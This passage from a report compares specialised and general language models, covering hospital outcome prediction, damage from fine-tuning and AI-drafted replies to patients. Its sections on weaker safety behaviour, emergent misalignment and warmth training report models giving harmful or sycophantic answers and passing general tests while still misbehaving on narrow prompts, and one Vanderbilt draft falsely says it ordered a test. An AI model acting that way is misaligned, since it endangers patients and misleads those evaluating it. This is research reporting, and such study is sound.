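The need for a prediction target explains much of this. A discharge note doesn't record whether the patient came back three weeks later, because the doctor wrote it before anyone knew. A model can therefore become very good at predicting the next token in these notes without learning which details suggest that a patient will return. In tests throughout Lang1's pre-training, its reading comprehension improved steadily, but its predictions stayed close to chance, even though half of its training text came from hospital notes. General instruction tuning didn't help. The model's predictions became good only after fine-tuning had connected notes with outcomes.

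The outcomes are also private. An insurer's refusal depends on how that insurer treats claims and how the hospital writes its notes, and few web pages describe either. Jiang (2025), in a talk with the same title as the paper, conjectured that the internet doesn't cover the knowledge these tasks require. The result for predicting deaths is consistent with this conjecture. Medical papers and case reports describe in great detail the signs that a patient is dying, and DeepSeek R1 scored 94.2% on this task without any training on NYU's data.

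Pre-training on private notes improved results even when all the labelled readmission data was available. In that case, Lang1 scored 4.71 points higher than an identical network that started from random parameters. Private notes were also much more useful than published medical text. With only 100 labelled examples, Lang1 scored up to 17.9 points higher than a version of Llama trained further on biomedical text. This suggests that hospitals with few labelled cases would gain most from pre-training on their notes.

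Some of these comparisons overstate Lang1's advantage. The researchers fine-tuned all of Lang1's parameters but used LoRA for the 70-billion-parameter model, because full fine-tuning needed too much memory. They could not read GPT-4o's probabilities, so they asked it each question ten times and counted the answers, which gives only eleven possible risk levels and leaves many patients tied. The small Llama model trails Lang1 by an average of 12.8 points, which is suspiciously large. On readmission, only 4.71 points separated Lang1 from a network with no pre-training. The two figures cover different tasks, but the larger gap may mean that the researchers did not find good training settings for Llama.

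The general models are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better, but they still wouldn't have NYU's data on patient outcomes. A fairer test would include the records of several hundred similar past patients, with their outcomes, in the prompt.

In *ReMedi* (2026), models fine-tuned to predict outcomes from patient records also did better than any prompted model. When asked directly whether patients would die, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted death for nearly everyone, so it identified 99.6% of the deaths but only 0.8% of the survivors. With step-by-step reasoning, it identified 58.9% of the survivors. These results don't necessarily contradict DeepSeek R1's AUROC of 94.2% at NYU, because AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. A model could rank them well and still set its threshold for predicting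 death far too low.

The hospital may not have needed a model like Lang1, because NYU already had an older system, NYUTron. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* introduced this BERT-style model with 109 million parameters, which scored between 78.7% and 94.9% on the same five kinds of prediction. Jiang and colleagues say that Lang1's average is only slightly higher. Lang1's main advantage is convenience, since a single model trained on all five tasks stayed within one point of five separate ones, while NYUTron needed a separate fine-tuned copy for each task. Lang1 also transferred well to another hospital. When predicting readmissions in Boston, the version tuned on NYU's patients scored 1.2 points below the version tuned on Boston's.

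Wasi (2026) argues in *Position* that biomedical language processing as a whole needs specialised models because mistakes are so dangerous. Lang1 supports a narrower claim, since its advantage comes from records and outcomes that other developers don't have. According to TechTarget, the NYU comparison of medical tools similarly recommended that hospitals build models on their own data and use general models for less sensitive work.

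### Finance, law and programming

In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a specialised model for finance, as Med-PaLM 2 was for medicine. It had 50 billion parameters, was pre-trained on a roughly even mix of financial and general text, and beat open general models of the time on financial tasks. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues gave similar tests to GPT-4. On a series of linked questions about figures in company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly without being shown any examples, while Bloomberg had reported 43% for its own model.

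Bloomberg has plenty of private data, but most of the financial text in its model's training set came from the web, where OpenAI could find it too. The tests also gave the model the report and asked it to read and calculate, and general models were rapidly getting better at both. A model trained on a bank's own loans to predict which borrowers will default would be more similar to Lang1.

In law, access to documents seems to matter more than training. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, put about 200 questions to GPT-4 and to legal research tools that search databases of cases and statutes. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it. The rate was about 17% for LexisNexis's tool, 33% for Westlaw's and 43% for GPT-4. But GPT-4 had no database to search, so the comparison is weak evidence of how it would have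 done with the same documents. The figures are also too old to describe today's products, though they do show that a legal database doesn't prevent errors. A tool can find a real case and misdescribe it, and a lawyer may be less likely to check when the citation is genuine.

On exams, however, Nori and colleagues found that Medprompt also worked for law and accounting, without any change to suit the subject.

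Programming is the hardest field for a specialised model to stay ahead in. In July 2025, Together AI and the research group Agentica released DeepSWE, which they made by training Alibaba's open Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning on about 4,500 programming tasks. It fixed 42.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software. That was about 20 points better than before the training, but two months earlier Anthropic had reported 72.7% for its general model Claude Sonnet 4.

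A programmer can check a software repair by running the tests, so anyone with enough computers can use the test results as a target for reinforcement learning. The companies behind the strongest general models do this on a large scale because their customers want code, so those models have already been trained for this task. A specialised model might still beat them on a company's private software if it could train on years of the company's repairs, for much the same reason that Lang1 wins at NYU.

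### Cost, speed and privacy

A specialised model can be the better choice even if it is no more accurate. The email-search model ART-E, for example, cost roughly a tenth as much to run as one of OpenAI's cheaper models.

Lang1-1B is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. At two bytes per parameter it takes up about 2 GB, while DeepSeek R1 needs more than 600 GB even at one byte per parameter. Lang1 is also fast, because the program reads off the probabilities of the answer options after a single run. A general model that reasons in writing produces hundreds or thousands of tokens for each patient. NYU also found that Lang1's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that among patients given a 20% risk of readmission, about 20% did come back. A hospital needs reliable risk estimates to decide how many patients it can follow up.

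Building such a model is expensive at the start. Jiang and colleagues put the cost of pre-training Lang1-1B at about $180,000, for roughly 30 days on 64 Nvidia H100 chips. They compare this to a routine computer upgrade for a large health system. The figure covers only computing, and NYU also needed researchers, engineers and 180 million notes. Continuing to pre-train an open model is cheaper, but in their tests the improvement levelled off sooner.

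As with rule-based systems, training a specialised model is worth the cost only for a very frequent task. A general model usually costs nothing until someone uses it, so a clinic that drafts fifty emails a day would take a long time to recover even a small training bill. Buying a specialised tool is different because the customers share the cost of building it. OpenEvidence gives US clinicians free access to its models, according to Bruce.

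For many hospitals, privacy is the strongest argument for a specialised system. Sending notes to an outside company exposes them to leaks and misuse. Jiang and colleagues warn that even with names removed, a language model may be able to identify the patient from the remaining details. If the hospital runs a model on its own computers, the notes stay in the hospital. The hospital can also inspect the model, and no supplier can change or withdraw it.

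Privacy is a reason to run a model locally, but a local model doesn't have to be specialised. A hospital can download an open general model, or pay for a protected copy of a commercial one, as NYU did with GPT-4o. Specialising helps because the models that fit on a hospital's own machines are usually weaker than the best general models, and training on the task can make up the difference. However, a model trained on patients' notes may memorise parts of them, so the hospital has to guard the model as carefully as the notes.

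A small general model on the clinic's own computer could use the leaflet to draft a reply to the patient who forgot her tablet, so the clinic doesn't need a specialised model for that. A specialised model would be better used to predict which patients are likely to stop taking their tablets. The clinic's prescription records might contain that answer, which isn't in any leaflet.

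## What can fine-tuning damage?

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things the developer never meant to change. It can weaken general abilities such as following instructions, cause the model to give wrong answers to questions it used to get right, and make it less likely to decline unsafe requests. Training on bad advice about one subject can lead to harmful answers about others. Developers can prevent much of this damage, but they will miss it if they only measure how well the model performs the new task.

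### Forgetting

The usual explanation for forgetting is that old and new abilities share parameters. When training adjusts the parameters to fit new data, it can overwrite values that earlier tasks depend on, according to *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025). The loss is calculated only on the new examples. If the clinic fine-tunes a model on its nurses' short replies, an update that makes those replies more probable lowers the loss, even if it makes the model worse at summarising a hospital letter.

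In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) measured the damage in three instruction-tuned models with roughly 4 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned each model on 9,600 questions and answers about new facts, from either engineering documents or recent biomedical articles. They then tested how many facts the model had learned and how far its scores had fallen on five general benchmarks. The table gives averages in percentage points.

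| Method | Gain on new facts | Loss on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| LoRA | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| Full fine-tuning with replay | 15.5 | 2.4 |

Much of the loss came from a change in how the models answered. On the general-knowledge benchmark, the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options without requiring a written answer, and the average score fell by only 0.4 points. On the four benchmarks that required a written answer, scores fell by 35 points on average. The training answers were about 30 tokens long, and the models had started to answer other requests just as briefly. On the instruction-following benchmark, the typical response shrank from 190 words to 20. One prompt asked for a letter to a friend, all in lowercase, about going to vote. A fine-tuned model wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." The model presumably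 kept some ability to write letters, but this response would not help a user who needed one.

Replay means mixing older kinds of material into the new training. Before fine-tuning, Shi and colleagues had the original model answer 9,600 general instructions. Every update then used as many of these saved answers as new examples, and the loss had a second term:

loss = loss on the new answers + 0.25 × D

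D is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on the saved answers have moved from the original model's. At each position, it is the sum over the vocabulary of p₀ × log(p₀ / p), where p₀ is a token's original probability and p is its current one. If the original model gave "Dear" a probability of 0.8 and "Hi" 0.2, and the model in training gives each 0.5, D is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or 0.19. D is 0 when the probabilities haven't changed. The penalty applies only to the general instructions, so the model can still learn the new facts.

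When the researchers used the ordinary next-token loss in place of D, the model lost 3.1 points if they replayed its own answers and 7.5 points if they replayed a public dataset's answers to the same instructions.

Developers can also replay pre-training text by mixing some of it into the fine-tuning data. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) found that as little as 1% stopped a model from forgetting its pre-training data. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that general text also helped with the new task. For instruction data, it helped as much as having 1.87 times as many examples. But many companies don't publish their pre-training text, so it is often more practical to use the model's own answers.

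### LoRA, reinforcement learning and gentler settings

LoRA halved the forgetting in Shi and colleagues' experiment, but the models also learned only a third as much. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared LoRA and full fine-tuning at equal levels of learning, using GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B and a range of learning rates. For any model trained with LoRA, the researchers could find a fully fine-tuned one that learned at least as much and forgot less, provided that full fine-tuning used the same optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into updates) as pre-training. Earlier work tested each method only at the learning rate that was best for the new task, which is partly why it found that LoRA forgets less.

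In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) compared six methods that train few parameters and found that LoRA limited forgetting most consistently.

At first, reinforcement learning seemed to do almost no damage to a model's other abilities. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer general-knowledge questions. Supervised fine-tuning raised its score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 14.6 points without lowering the average on other tasks.

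*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than ordinary supervised training because it uses the model's own answers, which tends to keep the model close to its original behaviour. In the paper's experiments, the KL divergence from the original model on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, regardless of the training method. On a small image-recognition problem, supervised training with labels chosen to minimise this divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so staying close to the original model seems to matter more than the method.

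In November 2026, Joshi, Srebro and Malach showed in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that supervised fine-tuning can also stay close to the original model. When they repeated Chen and colleagues' experiment with different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the general-knowledge questions and did essentially no damage. Lower learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per update) generally did less harm. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions and chose the settings in two ways.

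| Settings chosen for | Gain in chemistry | Loss on earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|
| The best chemistry score | 36.8 | 8.5 |
| Chemistry and earlier abilities together | 34.6 | 1.4 |

Gaining the last 2.2 points in chemistry lowered scores elsewhere by 7.1 points. A model with 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The large losses in earlier studies therefore partly reflect their training settings. But gentler settings do not always prevent substantial losses. On American bar exam questions, the best compromise raised scores by 23.3 points but still lowered scores elsewhere by 9.9.

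Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), models could no longer repeat some of their earlier successes in the subject they were training on, and replaying successful attempts reduced this forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a small Qwen model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but that the model took longer to learn the new task.

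### False answers from new facts

Training a model on unfamiliar facts can make it wrong about facts it already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, showed this with Google's PaLM 2. They had the model answer each question 170 times, using ten prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested them on other questions.

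The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and the harm appeared as it learned them.

| Facts in the training data | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ones the model usually or sometimes got right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Only unknown ones | 37.5% | 25.8% |

After 50 passes through the unknown facts, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions that it had reliably got right before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues summarised their results with a formula:

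accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of training examples that are known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the share that are unknown facts it has learned to answer. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The researchers could avoid the damage by stopping early or removing the unknown facts, but either way they would give up on teaching the model anything new.

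A common guess was that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to give answers it has no basis for. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) later tested this and reproduced the original effect. In a small Qwen model, accuracy on known facts that were not in the training data fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. It stayed near 96% when the training data contained only known facts.

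The researchers then invented facts, some about things with realistic names, such as a place called Bergadena, and others about random codes. Fine-tuning on the facts with realistic names damaged the model's answers about real things, and the damage grew with the number of facts. Even a million facts about random codes did almost no damage. This suggests that new facts interfere with stored facts that resemble them. If the model had instead picked up a habit of making things up, the codes should have done as much harm as the names. Such interference would be a concern for a clinic that fine-tunes a model on newly approved medicines, because drug names often resemble one another.

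Kaplan and colleagues' main remedy, self-distillation, uses the same kind of penalty as Shi and colleagues' replay. They trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and penalised later departures from the copy's probabilities. Accuracy on known facts then fell by only about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. LoRA did much worse. Training only the attention layers also protected the known facts, but the model then learned just 1% of the new ones, which would be an advantage for a clinic that wants it to learn only its nurses' style.

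The damage depends on the mix of new and known facts as well as the number of new ones. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented people's birth years, universities and other details. Even a few new facts did serious harm if every example of that type was new, for instance if the training data contained no familiar birth years. The model paid less attention to the person's name in the question and relied more on the words around it. Adding a few known facts near the end of training repaired much of the damage. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), however, replaying old knowledge only partly helped.

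### Weaker safety behaviour

Developers train models to decline some requests and to send people to a professional when necessary. Fine-tuning on ordinary, well-meant examples can weaken this behaviour, as *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Examples in medicine or law nearly always answer the question, so fine-tuning on them makes the model more likely to answer in general. A patient might ask the clinic's model to confirm that she can double her dose without speaking to anyone. The nurses' old emails may contain very few refusals of such requests, so a model fine-tuned on them could be more likely to agree.

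The format of the training examples also affects safety. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on harmless medical, programming and science data. Reformatting the answers in that data was enough to make the resulting models safer or less safe, so a supplier can't judge the risk just by checking the examples for harmful content.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their general counterparts. Medical training did not significantly improve safety overall. It made Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe but UltraMedical consistently safer, and its effect on MedGemma depended on the model's size. So medical training doesn't have to weaken safety, but a good score on medical questions is little evidence that a model is safe. The test was for robots that assist patients, and the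 ranking might be different for emails.

Refusing harmful requests is also an earlier ability that training can disturb, so the remedies for forgetting should help preserve it. Joshi and colleagues' tests of earlier abilities included refusing such requests and resisting attempts to get around the model's safeguards. At high learning rates, most of the decline came from these tests and others that required written responses. Gentler settings reduced the overall decline. For each task they tried on the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers could have chosen the same settings using only three tests, of general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, instead of all nine categories.

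Shi and colleagues did not test whether their replay method preserves safety. Their general instructions covered mathematics, programming, translation and similar work, so a supplier using the method would probably need to add requests the model should refuse.

### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

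*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect with wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. For each subject, the researchers generated 6,000 questions and had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it misbehave on unrelated questions, and the subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than the obviously wrong ones. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that good versions of such datasets don't have a comparable effect, so extra training alone can't be the reason. It also reports that other researchers have reproduced the effect in several families of models, even with rank-1 LoRA.

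The proposed cause is that a general trait is easier to learn than a narrow rule. A model could fit bad medical answers by learning "give bad advice about medicine" or simply "give bad advice". Both rules lower the loss, and training doesn't penalise the general one because the data cover only medicine. The general rule may also need a smaller change to the parameters, because the model can already imitate the many careless and malicious characters in its pre-training text. The narrow rule requires it to behave badly in medicine and well everywhere else.

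Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to add a penalty for changes in its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training favoured a solution that affected other subjects too, which achieved a lower loss for the same size of change. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* points to a similar case in which models trained on facts from a particular century later reasoned as if they were living in it.

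*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) proposes an alternative to the theory that the model is adopting a bad character, which is that training a model to contradict what it has already learned can itself cause misalignment. The paper builds on an earlier finding that training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems also made a model more prone to "evil" behaviour. The simplest version of the bad-character theory doesn't easily explain that finding, because a wrong sum isn't malicious. The finding does fit the idea that models learn a broad tendency to give wrong answers.

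A more practical objection is that real training data are rarely all bad. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on datasets that were half bad advice and half ordinary conversations. Only one, trained on risky financial advice, showed significant misalignment, at 18% (give or take 8 points). Both models trained on bad medical advice showed almost none.

But mixing in good data may only hide the problem. *Knowingly Wrong* cites work from 2026 that tested this remedy and two others, further training on good examples and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts asking for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show it without the instruction. After each remedy, models looked safe on general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original training data. A model trained on bad medical advice could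 therefore pass a health supplier's tests of general conversation and still misbehave on medical questions.

### Training for warmth

A clinic might well train a model to sound kind, though it is unlikely to train one on thousands of dangerous answers. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues studied this kind of training in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They had existing replies rewritten in a warmer style and fine-tuned models on the results. The instructions were to use empathy, reassurance and an informal tone, "as if speaking directly to a trusted friend", while keeping every factual detail unchanged.

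The warmer models made more factual errors and were more sycophantic, agreeing more readily with users' mistaken beliefs. False information in the training data is probably not the main cause, since the instructions required the facts to be preserved. People who want to be kind often soften bad news or avoid contradicting someone, and a model may have learned from pre-training text that warmth and agreement go together. If so, this is another case in which training for one trait strengthens a related one. But the instructions also called for reassuring users and validating their feelings, so the examples themselves may have encouraged some of the agreement.

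Suppose the patient writes, "I'm so worried. I took two tablets to catch up, but that's fine, isn't it?" A warm reply that agrees with her could be dangerous. The clinic could include training examples in which a nurse kindly corrects a patient, but it would have to test whether this solves the problem.

### Commercial health and email systems

Most of these experiments used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and several used invented facts or deliberately bad answers. They apply most directly to a hospital or small company that fine-tunes an open model itself. Even for them, the damage is often moderate. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary medical fine-tuning lowered a model's average on general benchmarks from 86.1 to 81.3. A method designed to reduce conflicts between the examples and the model's confident predictions kept the average at 84.5, with slightly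 better medical scores.

Models from large developers seem to forget less than the experiments suggest. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, examined almost 30 commonly used combinations of models and training methods. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly afterwards, because new successes can hide these losses in an average score. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models usually forgot less. Forgetting affected cultural knowledge more than most other abilities. Merging a trained model with its base, as the German medical study did, was not a reliable remedy.

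Some developers already use replay. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Super with a data mix that included some of the model's original training data and new answers from the unmodified model.

Fine-tuning can damage even a large commercial model, as it did when GPT-4o developed emergent misalignment. But that took training on thousands of wrong answers, and a clinic's checked correspondence should contain few. Email assistants probably run less risk of forgetting, since Panza kept nearly all of its general ability. Warmth is a more realistic concern for both kinds of product, because their makers may deliberately train them to be friendly.

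Outsiders can't measure fine-tuning damage in tools such as OpenEvidence because their base models are unpublished. A product that relies only on instructions and retrieved documents adds no fine-tuning damage, but it still has the underlying model's faults.

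## Are AI-drafted replies to patients' messages safe and useful?

AI drafts help some clinicians answer patients' messages, but in most trials clinicians used fewer than half of the drafts and saved little time overall. Safety depends mainly on the clinician who reads each draft before sending it. Hospitals have studied reply speed in far more detail than how many mistakes clinicians miss in the drafts.

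Hospitals want AI to draft replies because patients send so many messages. Patients' messages to providers rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, according to *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026). Office visits rose too, so the messages don't seem to have replaced appointments.

### From the patient's message to the draft

Most of the live trials used the medical record system made by Epic, a US software company. When a patient writes to the clinic through its website or app (the patient portal), Epic's software sends the message to a language model, along with a prompt and some of the patient's record, and shows the clinician the draft. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, clinicians at one New York health system could start from the draft, start from a blank page or reply in their usual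 way.

*Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) describes Epic's tool as combining the company's own prompts with selected clinical information about the patient. At Ohio State University, for example, the model received the patient's medications but not the clinic notes, according to *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025). If the patient who forgot her tablet wrote to that clinic, the draft could name her medicine but could not take account of a note in which her doctor had changed the usual instructions.

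The drafting model appears to be a general instruction-following model. Epic has used OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, and descriptions of the tool mention prompts but no fine-tuning on a hospital's own replies. Hospitals have improved the drafts by rewriting the prompts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that this raised the share of drafts that staff used in New York from 12% to 20%. To limit invented facts, some safeguards make the model cautious about giving medical information. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* suggests that this caution may be one reason doctors often found the drafts unhelpful.

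### A simulation with cancer patients' messages

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that provided an early warning about AI-drafted replies. GPT-4 generated 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a medical history and a question, and an oncologist edited them for realism. GPT-4 then drafted the replies. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages themselves, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send.

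In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), the doctors judged that the unedited draft could cause severe harm, and in one rating that it could cause death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or failed to convey the urgency. Medical knowledge errors were a less common cause, so a high score on an exam benchmark such as MedQA would be little reassurance that a model's drafts are safe.

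The drafts also changed what the doctors wrote. The replies they wrote unaided averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts kept much the same content as the originals. Compared with the unaided replies, they less often told patients to come in and more often gave general education and self-care advice. Agreement between doctors on the content, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.10 to 0.52.

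Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors had adopted the model's assessment of the patient as well as its wording. Some of the agreement may arise simply because doctors have little reason to delete a correct paragraph about managing nausea, even if they would never have taken the time to write one. It is more worrying when a draft fails to tell the patient to come in, because nothing in the draft reminds the doctor to add that instruction.

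### The first hospital deployments

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, a few of them in live record systems. The table shows three of these and the New York study.

| Place | Drafts used | Effect on time | Staff's opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 20% | No change in reading or writing time | Lower scores for workload and exhaustion |
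| UC San Diego | not given | Longer reading time, no change in reply time | Mixed |
| Colorado | 12% | not given | Nurses keener than doctors |
| New York | 19.4% | Replies 6.76% faster | Doctors wanted shorter drafts, support staff more empathetic ones |

The San Diego trial was the only randomised one. It gave 25 physicians the drafts immediately and 27 later, and compared them with 70 others. Physicians with drafts spent longer reading and sent longer replies. UC San Diego's *study reveals ai enhances physician patient communication* nevertheless argues that the drafts eased physicians' mental burden, because they could edit an empathetic draft instead of starting from nothing. Stanford's survey results fit this, but the survey had only 73 participants and no control group.

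Nurses may benefit more than doctors from AI-drafted replies. English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, tested the drafts with several kinds of staff in Colorado. More than 90% of the nurses believed that the drafts improved efficiency, empathy and tone, but the study included only 12 nurses. Some drafts became more useful once the prompt included the doctor's latest assessment and plan for the patient.

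In the New York study, AI drafts saved about 20 seconds per message, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received none, so it wrote about four unnecessary drafts for each message a clinician answered. Spending five seconds on each unnecessary draft would cancel the 20-second saving.

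### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Later studies were much larger, but they still left doubts about whether AI drafts save time. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center, which introduced Epic's tool in December 2024. Patients got an answer 29.5% sooner when clinicians used a draft, but adoption of the tool was associated with an 8.6% increase in overall turnaround time.

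Both figures can be right. Clinicians probably use drafts for easy messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway. Reading and rejecting a draft may also slow the other replies. Because Columbia did not assign the drafts at random, the study can't show how much of the 29.5% the drafts caused.

The tool also did not reduce evening and weekend work overall. Using a draft lowered the share of after-hours replies by 3.67 percentage points for questions about test results that arrived during the day, but raised it by 4.52 points for messages that arrived outside working hours. Some patients will welcome an after-hours reply, but the clinician has only moved work into the evening. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts, also found low use, inconsistent time savings and an almost universal need for editing.

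But better drafts are possible. In 2026, Cao and colleagues compared Epic's drafts with those of a system the Mayo Clinic runs itself. In Mayo's system, one model fetches relevant information from the hospital's records and the radiation department's database, and a second model writes the reply. Six clinicians, who didn't know which system had written each draft, rated replies to 51 messages. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while Mayo's averaged 4.27 with GPT-4.1 as the writer and 4.39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians thought that about 70% of Mayo's drafts needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's.

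Nobody had fine-tuned the Mayo models, so a hospital can get much better drafts without changing any parameters. Retrieval is the most likely reason for the difference, since Epic's drafts became less complete as the questions got harder and Mayo's barely did. But the two systems also differed in their prompts and perhaps their models. The researchers tested their own hospital's system, and they left out messages that depended on information the models couldn't see. The gap was smaller for correctness than for completeness and empathy, and the clinicians often disagreed about what was correct.

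### Training on a clinic's own replies

Fine-tuning on past replies makes drafts sound more like the clinic's staff, but it has not outperformed a well-prompted general model. In *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune Meta's LLaMA-65B on 499,286 messages and replies from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Four primary care physicians then rated replies to ten questions without knowing who or what had written them.

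The tuned model's replies had a median length of 200 characters, against 2,025 for GPT-4's. Reviewers found the shorter replies more typical of a primary care doctor, but rated them about the same as the real replies and well below ChatGPT's, as one would expect from a model that had learned to imitate hurried replies. Adding 5,000 questions with answers that GPT-3.5 had rewritten brought the ratings close to ChatGPT's. The study fine-tuned LLaMA, a weaker model than GPT-4, so it doesn't show what fine-tuning a stronger model would achieve.

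A model trained on old replies can also repeat advice that is out of date or statements that are no longer true. One draft recommended ciprofloxacin for traveller's diarrhoea although current guidance preferred azithromycin, and the researchers traced this to prescriptions in the training data. Another draft mentioned a urine test to a patient with a suspected bladder infection and said, "I have placed an order for this". Doctors write this after ordering a test, but the model had ordered nothing. The draft still ranked third of the 70 replies. If a clinician sent it without ordering the test, the patient would arrive at the laboratory and there would be no order.

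A larger comparison came from Dartmouth. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on 144,000 past conversations. They scored each draft against a clinician's own reply to the same message. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, and the two combine as

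edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a draft has ten sentences and the clinician's reply has four, two of which match sentences in the draft, precision is 0.2, recall is 0.5 and edit-F1 is 0.29. The table gives averages for 100 partly synthetic messages, so the last column can't be calculated exactly from the other two.

| Source of the draft | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 |
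|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, simple prompt | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Small models, supervised fine-tuning | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Small models, preference training | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed prompt | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Another clinician | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

After supervised fine-tuning, clinicians had less to delete but more to add. The best single model with preference training scored 0.25, almost level with Gemini, which matters to a hospital that wants to keep messages on its own computers. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret these scores as a 25–26% reduction in editing. But the measure counts sentences, not time, and deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one. It also penalises a good reply that differs from the one the clinician wrote. Even a colleague's reply scored 0.24, so a model trained on a whole clinic's replies may never match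 each clinician closely. Tuning a model for each clinician, as Panza does for individual email users, might help.

Someone needs to ask the clinic's patient which medicine she takes. Clinicians asked about medication in 30% of their replies. The small models did so in 5% with a simple prompt, 2% after supervised fine-tuning and 20% after preference training. Paid experts wrote most of the clinicians' replies in this comparison, using a list of what a good reply might include. The training replies came from ordinary working days, when staff may ask less. A clinic therefore can't rely on its old emails to teach a model to ask questions. It would have to select replies in which staff asked questions, or train the model on preferences.

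### Does the clinician's check work?

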